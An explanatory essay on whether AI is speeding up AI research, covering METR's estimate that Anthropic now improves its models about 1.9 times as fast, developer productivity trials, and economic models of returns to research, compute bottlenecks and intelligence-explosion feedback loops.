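The best outside evidence on a laboratory's overall pace is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of roughly 2.5 full-time staff working inside the company from August to October. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

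The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. METR estimates that this score has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The 95% confidence interval is 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable ways of analysing the data give values from 1.1 to 2.9.

METR guesses that AI is responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. If so, Anthropic would still be improving its models about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI's added contribution. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident faster growth in training compute does not explain the change. Other factors probably mattered more in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

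The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its recent rise look steeper than it was. Another possible explanation it gives is that Anthropic's models may be tuned less closely to benchmarks than competitors' models are, so the index understates their abilities.

According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a single jump with Mythos and otherwise unchanged progress could explain the data if only public models are counted. Including recent unreleased internal models makes that explanation much less convincing and raises the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

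Anthropic's position is close to METR's, although its public wording suggested a wider gap. In August the company said AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the same document gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a figure of 1.97. METR judged in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the company's July models had plausibly crossed its early-warning threshold for automated research.

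These results are good evidence that Anthropic has sped up, but weaker evidence of how much AI contributed. The index covers well-specified tasks with clear answers, so progress on messier work could be slower. METR says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers can't check the reasoning behind the 80%.

Anthropic's acceleration doesn't contradict Google DeepMind's steady trend, because the companies use different indexes and may use AI differently in their research. OpenAI aims to have a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028, but that goal isn't evidence of its current speed.

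### What happens in controlled trials

A randomised trial can show what would have happened without AI, which a trend can't. Joel Becker and colleagues at METR ran the best-known such trial in early 2025. Sixteen experienced developers listed 246 real tasks on open-source projects they knew well, and the researchers randomly chose whether they could use AI on each. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, but the tasks took 19% longer with it. Afterwards, they still believed AI had cut their time by about 20%.

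The developers used early-2025 models, so the slowdown finding is out of date. Their mistaken belief is still relevant because it shows how far people can misjudge their own productivity.

METR began a larger trial in August 2025 and reported on it in February 2026 (METR, 2026). The ten or so developers who returned from the original trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. New recruits took an estimated 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

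Both estimates are probably too low. Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, so some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of the participants said they had not submitted some tasks. Suppose AI saves a developer 80% of the time on one task and 5% on another. If the developer submits only the second task, the trial measures a saving of 5%. It is also harder now to measure how long a task takes, because a developer can run several agents at once and do something else while the agents work. METR decided to redesign the experiment.

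Surveys avoid the refusal problem but again rely on self-assessment. In a survey published in May, METR (2026) asked separately about speed and value. An engineer might use AI to build a chart in one hour that would have taken 20 hours by hand. That is a 20-fold gain in speed, but it adds little value if nobody would have thought the chart worth 20 hours. Measuring only speed can also understate AI's benefit, because it can miss how AI helps people move to more valuable tasks.

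Laboratory staff may gain more from AI than the developers in METR's trials, who worked on open-source software rather than frontier AI research. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) points out that laboratory researchers know their models' strengths unusually well, and that companies naturally adapt new models to their own staff's work. The report came from a workshop held in July 2025 by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. One successful researcher at the workshop said AI could do some well-chosen tasks in 30 minutes that would have taken hours.

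### Where the saved time goes

Another participant had used internal AI tools to generate about a thousand reinforcement learning environments, the practice tasks a company trains its models on. No one person could have made that many without AI. But the environments improve a model only once it trains on them, which takes compute, and somebody has to find out which ones help.

Scientists in other fields report the same kind of queue. In a survey, 637 British and American researchers said AI saved them about seven hours a week, yet nearly half reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. Mihai Codreanu, who co-led the study, told Gamble in an interview for *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (2026) that tasks AI may not yet do well still hold back discovery. AI researchers can run most of their experiments on computers, so their queues should be shorter than those of, say, biologists,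 but a large training run still takes weeks.

Checking AI's work also takes up some of the time it saves. Google's developers review the code that AI generates, and a wrong result in an experiment can be harder to notice than a bug that crashes a program.

Research also requires choosing what to try next. Anthropic tested this by having Claude propose the next step at difficult points in real research sessions. The Next Web reports that Claude matched the human researcher's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. That is rapid improvement, but the human's choice was not necessarily right, and agents have done much worse when they had to invent a whole method.

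None of these limits has stopped Anthropic from speeding up so far. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of specific bottlenecks.

### Why experts read the same evidence differently

At the CSET workshop, most people with strong views expected either rapid progress towards highly automated research or slower progress that would level off much earlier. Toner and colleagues warn that new evidence may not settle the disagreement, because each side can use its assumptions to explain away results that seem to contradict its view.

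For example, AI models at the time were bad at using a mouse and keyboard. The sceptics could take this as a sign of limited general intelligence, while the others could blame poor software tools that companies would soon fix. When the share of automated tasks rises, the others take it as support for their view, because they expect each automated task to help automate the next. The sceptics reply that companies automate the tasks that are easiest to describe and check, so fast progress on those only brings them to the hard ones sooner.

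Behind these arguments are different pictures of research:

| Picture | What happens as AI does more | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity multiplier | AI takes over an ever larger share of the work, though the gains may or may not keep growing | Less and less |
| Amdahl's law | Some tasks stay hard to automate and limit the overall pace | The same hard tasks as before |
| Expanding pie | Further progress keeps requiring new kinds of work | New tasks that AI can't yet do |

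All three are compatible with AI writing 90% of a laboratory's code. To tell them apart, outsiders would need to know how researchers' jobs change over time. If researchers keep moving to new kinds of work as AI takes over the old ones, the expanding pie fits better. If they stay stuck on the same few tasks while everything else gets faster, Amdahl's law fits better.

Toner and colleagues also suggest tracking how much compute a company gives to experiments designed by AI and how much to those designed by people. A company that uses expensive chips to test an agent's ideas presumably thinks they are good. They also propose counting the improvements for which AI would deserve to be first author, which would measure its contribution to results and not just to code.

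They rate the pace at which training methods improve as one of three measurements that are both especially valuable and feasible. A company can express this pace as a compute-equivalent gain, which, unlike a benchmark score, doesn't rise just because the company bought more chips. This could help show whether better methods contributed to results like Gemini 4 Argon's, where a high score came with extra compute. Showing what caused any acceleration would still require comparing research done with and without AI.

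Companies already collect some of this information, but they publish it voluntarily and have reasons to be selective. Toner and colleagues discuss reporting sensitive details privately to governments and releasing more general figures to the public. The public version may leave out a lot. In METR's work at Anthropic, for example, Anthropic said it made redactions to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers.

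## Could the gains compound into accelerating progress?

METR estimates that Anthropic now improves its models about 1.9 times as fast as before, but that doesn't show whether the pace will keep rising. A tool can double a laboratory's speed once without causing any further acceleration. For progress to keep accelerating, each improvement in AI has to bring the next one sooner, even though researchers tend to find the easiest ideas first. Cunningham and colleagues call this a "self-sustaining acceleration" if it continues without growth in compute or the number of human researchers.

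### Three feedback loops

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) distinguish three feedback loops in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*. In the software loop, AI improves training methods, data and programs. In the chip technology loop, AI designs better chips and better ways to make them. In the chip production loop, AI and robots build more chips and more factories.

| Loop | Main delay | Cases so far | Chance that it accelerates by itself |
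|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About 3 months to train a leading model | AutoML, architecture discovery, kernels | 50% |
| Chip technology | Months to adapt factories, then many months to make enough chips | AlphaChip's layouts, AI-designed circuits | 65% |
| Chip production | Years to build a factory | None yet | 80% |

The percentages are rough guesses for a case in which AI already does all the work in the loop and neither regulation nor conflict slows it down.

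Within the software loop, optimizing kernels brings the quickest gains, but the chip's peak speed limits them, so Cunningham and colleagues expect such work to produce a "growth spurt" that soon ends. Gains from a new architecture have no limit that close, but they come only after someone has trained a model with it. Ordinary AutoML contributes to the loop only if the model it improves is then used to do research.

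Chip design is the fast part of the chip technology loop. A factory can start making a new design within weeks, but a better machine for printing circuits has to be built and installed first. Replacing the existing chips takes even longer. NVIDIA's revenue from AI chips has doubled roughly every 12 months, which suggests that it would take about a year to make as many new chips as already exist.

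### When each doubling comes sooner

Suppose AI does all the research, using a fixed stock of chips. Let A be software efficiency and R the cumulative research effort, and suppose that

A = Rʳ

The exponent r is the returns to research, the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative effort doubles once. The condition for acceleration follows in three steps:

1. For A to double, R has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). Each doubling of efficiency therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much effort as the last.
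2. Once efficiency has doubled, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so the effort goes in twice as fast.
3. Time is effort divided by speed, so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the last.

If r is 1.5, each doubling needs 1.59 times as much effort but the workforce has doubled, so it takes about 0.79 times as long and progress accelerates. If r is 0.7, each doubling needs 2.69 times as much effort and takes about 1.35 times as long, so progress slows down. The dividing line is r = 1. If the first doubling takes six months, the next four go like this:

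| Returns to research | Length of each doubling, in months | Time for a 32-fold gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 6, 4.8, 3.8, 3.0, 2.4 | 20 months |
| 1 | 6, 6, 6, 6, 6 | 30 months |
| 0.7 | 6, 8.1, 10.9, 14.6, 19.7 | 59 months |

In the last row, AI would still be doing all the research. Full automation could give progress a large initial boost that later fades.

In a companion note, *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill add up the values of r when several loops run together. If software had an r of 0.7 and chip technology an r of 0.5, neither would accelerate alone, but together they would, because their total is 1.2. They think the real value for chip technology is much higher, perhaps 4. Historically, doubling all the inputs to hardware research came with about five doublings of computation per dollar. They adjust this figure for the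 share of the inputs that is mental work, the extra ability that more compute gives a model, and ideas getting harder to find. Several of these adjustments are guesses.

### How large is r for software?

The most widely used estimates come from Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. They looked at computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. For each, they took the number of published papers per year as the research effort and an existing estimate of efficiency growth as the output, then worked out which values of r fitted both. The central estimates run from about 1.2 to 1.9:

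| Field | Central estimate of r | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Reinforcement learning | about 1.2 | 0.38 to 2.71 |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |

Only the interval for language models lies wholly above 1, and that interval doesn't account for errors in the method itself. The number of papers is a poor measure of research effort. For example, transformers use residual connections, which owe a lot to computer vision research that a count of language papers leaves out. Ho and Whitfill also had only an average rate of efficiency growth for each field, so they had to assume that progress was steady.

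They tried a second method for language models, using OpenAI's spending on compute and its staff numbers since late 2022. When progress is steady, r equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research inputs. With compute given two-thirds of the weight and staff one-third, and with growth rates on a logarithmic scale, that gives

r = 1.10 ÷ (0.67 × 1.30 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.96

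So r for the same field is 1.89 or just under 1, depending on how one measures effort. The second method has the opposite flaw to the first, since it ignores everything OpenAI learned from outsiders.

In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) calculate that the paper-based estimates, averaged over the three fields, imply that each doubling would take 76% as long as the last. With an initial doubling time of 4.5 months, progress would be ten times as fast as today within about a year and a half, if r stayed the same and nothing else slowed it down.

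That timetable depends on a questionable number. The averaged estimates imply that doubling the number of researchers at any one time makes discoveries come 2.6 times as fast. Economists usually assume that the rate at most doubles, because researchers duplicate one another's work. If it exactly doubled and r stayed at 1.39, progress would still accelerate, but more slowly, with each doubling taking 82% as long as the last and the tenfold speed-up taking about 23 months.

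### What if experiments need more chips?

Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day, and that an AI needs about 500,000 tokens to do a day of research. Once models are good enough, and if they cost no more to run than today's, OpenAI could have an automated workforce equivalent to 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten. The main objection to a software-driven explosion is that these researchers would all have to share the company's existing chips for their experiments, so most would end up waiting.

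How serious this is depends on the elasticity of substitution between compute and research labour, which measures how easily one can replace the other. If researchers' pay rises by 1% relative to the price of compute and companies respond by using 2% more compute per researcher, the elasticity is 2.

With an elasticity above 1, extra researchers can make up for a shortage of compute, for instance by designing better experiments. At 1, they still help, but less. If compute has two-thirds of the weight, doubling the researchers alone raises research effort by a factor of only 2^(1/3), or about 1.26. Ho and Whitfill point out that this weighting divides their estimates of r by three, which puts all of them below 1. With an elasticity below 1, extra researchers eventually add almost nothing, and at zero they add nothing without more experiments.

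The limit on the speed-up can still be high. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Tom Davidson uses a standard formula with an elasticity of about 0.83. Under that formula, an unlimited supply of superhuman AI researchers would speed up software progress about 30-fold. That would rule out endless acceleration, but a laboratory could get a very large speed-up before nearing the limit.

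In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure the elasticity. They gathered 27 company-years of data on pay, staff, compute and GPU prices at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, and checked how compute per employee changed as compute became cheaper relative to pay.

The basic model gives an elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute of 2.58, which means researchers could easily replace compute. The other model assumes that useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models, and it gives −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in theory, but this estimate is not statistically different from zero. If the second model is right, adding researchers would barely help without more compute.

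The same data can support both answers because the price of compute fell while the size of a leading training run grew. Suppose compute halves in price and the leading run becomes four times as large. An experiment on the scale of the leading run then costs twice as much. Companies also spend a growing share of their research budgets on compute. If research depends on the total number of FLOP, this suggests substitution, because companies have moved towards an input that got cheaper. If it depends on large experiments, they are spending more on something that got more expensive, which suggests that they can't do without it.

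More data of this kind would not show which model is right, and the existing data are weak. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always one-third of training compute at every company. In effect, they assumed that the number of large experiments a company could run never changed, although that number is one of the two inputs in the second model. They warn that this could make the second result badly wrong. The one-third ratio is also hard to reconcile with an estimate, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, that final training runs took only about a tenth of OpenAI's research compute in 2024.

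Proponents also point out that compute per researcher has changed by orders of magnitude in the past without either compute or researchers becoming a hard bottleneck. In the discussion below the essay on compute bottlenecks, Davidson accepted this as a good objection to the simple formula, but thought it was weaker if the input that matters is experiments close to the size of leading models.

Better algorithms could also relieve the shortage. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* notes that better algorithms have made experiments and training runs more efficient in the past. In Whitfill and Wu's second model, they don't relieve the shortage, because an algorithm that makes experiments cheaper also lets companies train a better leading AI model for the same money, and the next experiments have to match that AI model.

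The disagreement is therefore about how well small experiments predict large ones. If researchers can learn what they need from runs a thousandth of the size, they can do a thousand times as many with the same compute. If AI researchers kept getting better at such predictions, the shortage of compute would keep easing. The sceptics' best evidence is that some gains appear only at large scale. Josephson reports in *How Fast Can Algorithms Advance Capabilities?* that the algorithms that help large models most also take the most compute to find and test.

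### Cheaper AI and more capable AI

The calculation of r assumed that AI does all the research. In practice AI takes over gradually, and progress could speed up or stall while people still do some of it.

In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) models this stage by separating two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do. Efficiency is how much work it does on those tasks per unit of compute. In his model, research needs every task, and doing more of one only partly makes up for doing too little of another.

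If AI only gets cheaper, the tasks that still need people set a limit. With unlimited AI labour, research can grow to at most

1 ÷ (1 − a)^(1/(1 − s))

times what the human researchers could do alone. Here a is the share of tasks that AI can do, and s is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. If s is zero, the formula reduces to Amdahl's law, and automating half the tasks at most doubles the output. Tadepalli uses 0.61, which allows about a sixfold gain at half the tasks and a gain of more than 350-fold at 90%. So the last few tasks matter a great deal.

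If AI only becomes more capable, the fixed number of chips limits progress. Each newly automated task takes compute away from the others, and the total amount of AI labour doesn't grow. A self-sustaining acceleration therefore requires AI both to become more capable and to need less compute for the same work, and the slower of these two improvements limits the pace.

Tadepalli calculates a version of r for each. On a logarithmic scale, software efficiency has grown by 0.92 a year (about 2.5-fold) and research staff by 0.86, so the value for efficiency is 0.92 ÷ 0.86 = 1.07. That is barely above the threshold, and the 95% interval runs from 0.45 to 2.52.

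For capability, Tadepalli gets 3.45, with an interval of 0.60 to 8.22. This figure relies on METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes in half its attempts. The horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli attributes 46% of its growth to software and estimates that each doubling automates about 60% of the remaining human work. He bases the 60% on the lengths of METR's 96 test tasks, but real research may well include more long projects than those tasks do.

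When he drew all the uncertain inputs at random 200,000 times, both conditions held in 49% of draws, though he stresses that this is not a 49% probability. Efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of draws, which is a more reliable result. Researchers also disagree about efficiency more than any other input. One of his four sources counts only improvements that work equally well at every scale, and by that measure efficiency grew by just 0.09 a year. The returns would then be about 0.1, and progress would soon fade.

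The model leaves out the compute needed for experiments, so it is too optimistic if that compute is a bottleneck. It may also be too pessimistic, because it treats an AI with much better judgement than any human about which ideas to pursue as only a more efficient AI.

Another partial-automation model, by Davidson and three economists, covers hardware as well as software. Chan and colleagues report that, in this model, automating both fast enough could in principle set off an explosion even while some tasks remain hard to automate. Nobody has good data on which research tasks will stay hard. Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* takes the sceptical view that models will get far better at writing code and finding bugs, but the systems they work on will stay under largely the same constraints.

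### Has automation reached the threshold?

Cunningham and colleagues estimated in September 2026 how far the software loop is from sustaining itself. They measure AI ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index and take r to be about 1. On their figures, doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index. For the loop to sustain itself, those 4.5 points have to double research productivity, so each point must raise it by at least 15%.

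Since coding agents appeared, each point has made research about 9% more productive. At that rate, doubling software efficiency makes research only about 1.5 times as productive, so the loop on its own would fade. But the gain per point has been rising.

The 9% is based on companies' and engineers' reports of their own productivity, which are weak evidence. The value of r could also be wrong. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research compute used for internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If total research effort is now growing faster than Cunningham and colleagues assume, and software efficiency hasn't improved correspondingly faster, r is lower than 1 and the threshold is higher than 15%.

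Chan and 21 co-authors, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and senior staff at OpenAI and Anthropic, also conclude that AI has not reached the threshold but is probably approaching it. They cite the calculation by Cunningham and colleagues, so their review is not a second measurement. Two of the economists who made that calculation call it "very loose" in METR's *Economics of recursive self-improvement* (2026). They find none of the evidence for a bottleneck overwhelming and can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

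Even if the software loop passed the threshold, the gains might be narrow. AI could become superhuman at making AI programs more efficient, where a computer can check the results, but improve much more slowly at work that depends on scarce data from the real world.

### Training runs, factories and physical limits

A loop can't run faster than its slowest necessary step. In the example with r = 1.5, the fifth doubling takes 2.4 months, but a leading training run takes about three months. If r never changed, efficiency would become infinite after 29 months, which is impossible, so r has to change before then.

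In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) shows that the kinds of growth that are possible depend on how long each round of the loop takes. If each round takes at least three months, at most four fit in a year, and no finite number of rounds can produce an infinite result. Progress can still accelerate, because each round can bring a bigger gain than the last. For example, four rounds might multiply efficiency by 2, 4, 8 and 16, for a 1,024-fold gain in a year. Developers can also make much faster improvements after a model's main training run, for instance by fine-tuning it or giving it better tools.

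Physical limits are further off. Davidson and colleagues estimate that software could become about a trillion times as efficient. The first model as able as the best humans might take 10²⁹ FLOP to train, while a person learns with the equivalent of about 10²⁴. Closing that gap would give a factor of 100,000, and the remaining factor of ten million is a very uncertain guess about how far software could surpass the brain. They think chips could become about a million times better before reaching a basic limit on energy efficiency, but only about a hundred times better with the current kind of technology. Building more chips, powered by energy captured on Earth, could add another factor of 100,000.

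The returns to research will fall below 1 before progress reaches these limits, perhaps long before, and the acceleration will then end. Sceptics think this could happen after one short burst of software gains, because further gains would need new chips and factories that take years to build. Proponents reply that the burst could still be very large, and that better AI might shorten the time needed to build them.

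Davidson and colleagues also describe a slower route, in which advances in software and chip technology can't sustain an acceleration on their own, so progress accelerates only once AI and robots can also expand chip production. Progress would begin at about the pace of 2020 to 2024 and speed up as the robots built more factories.
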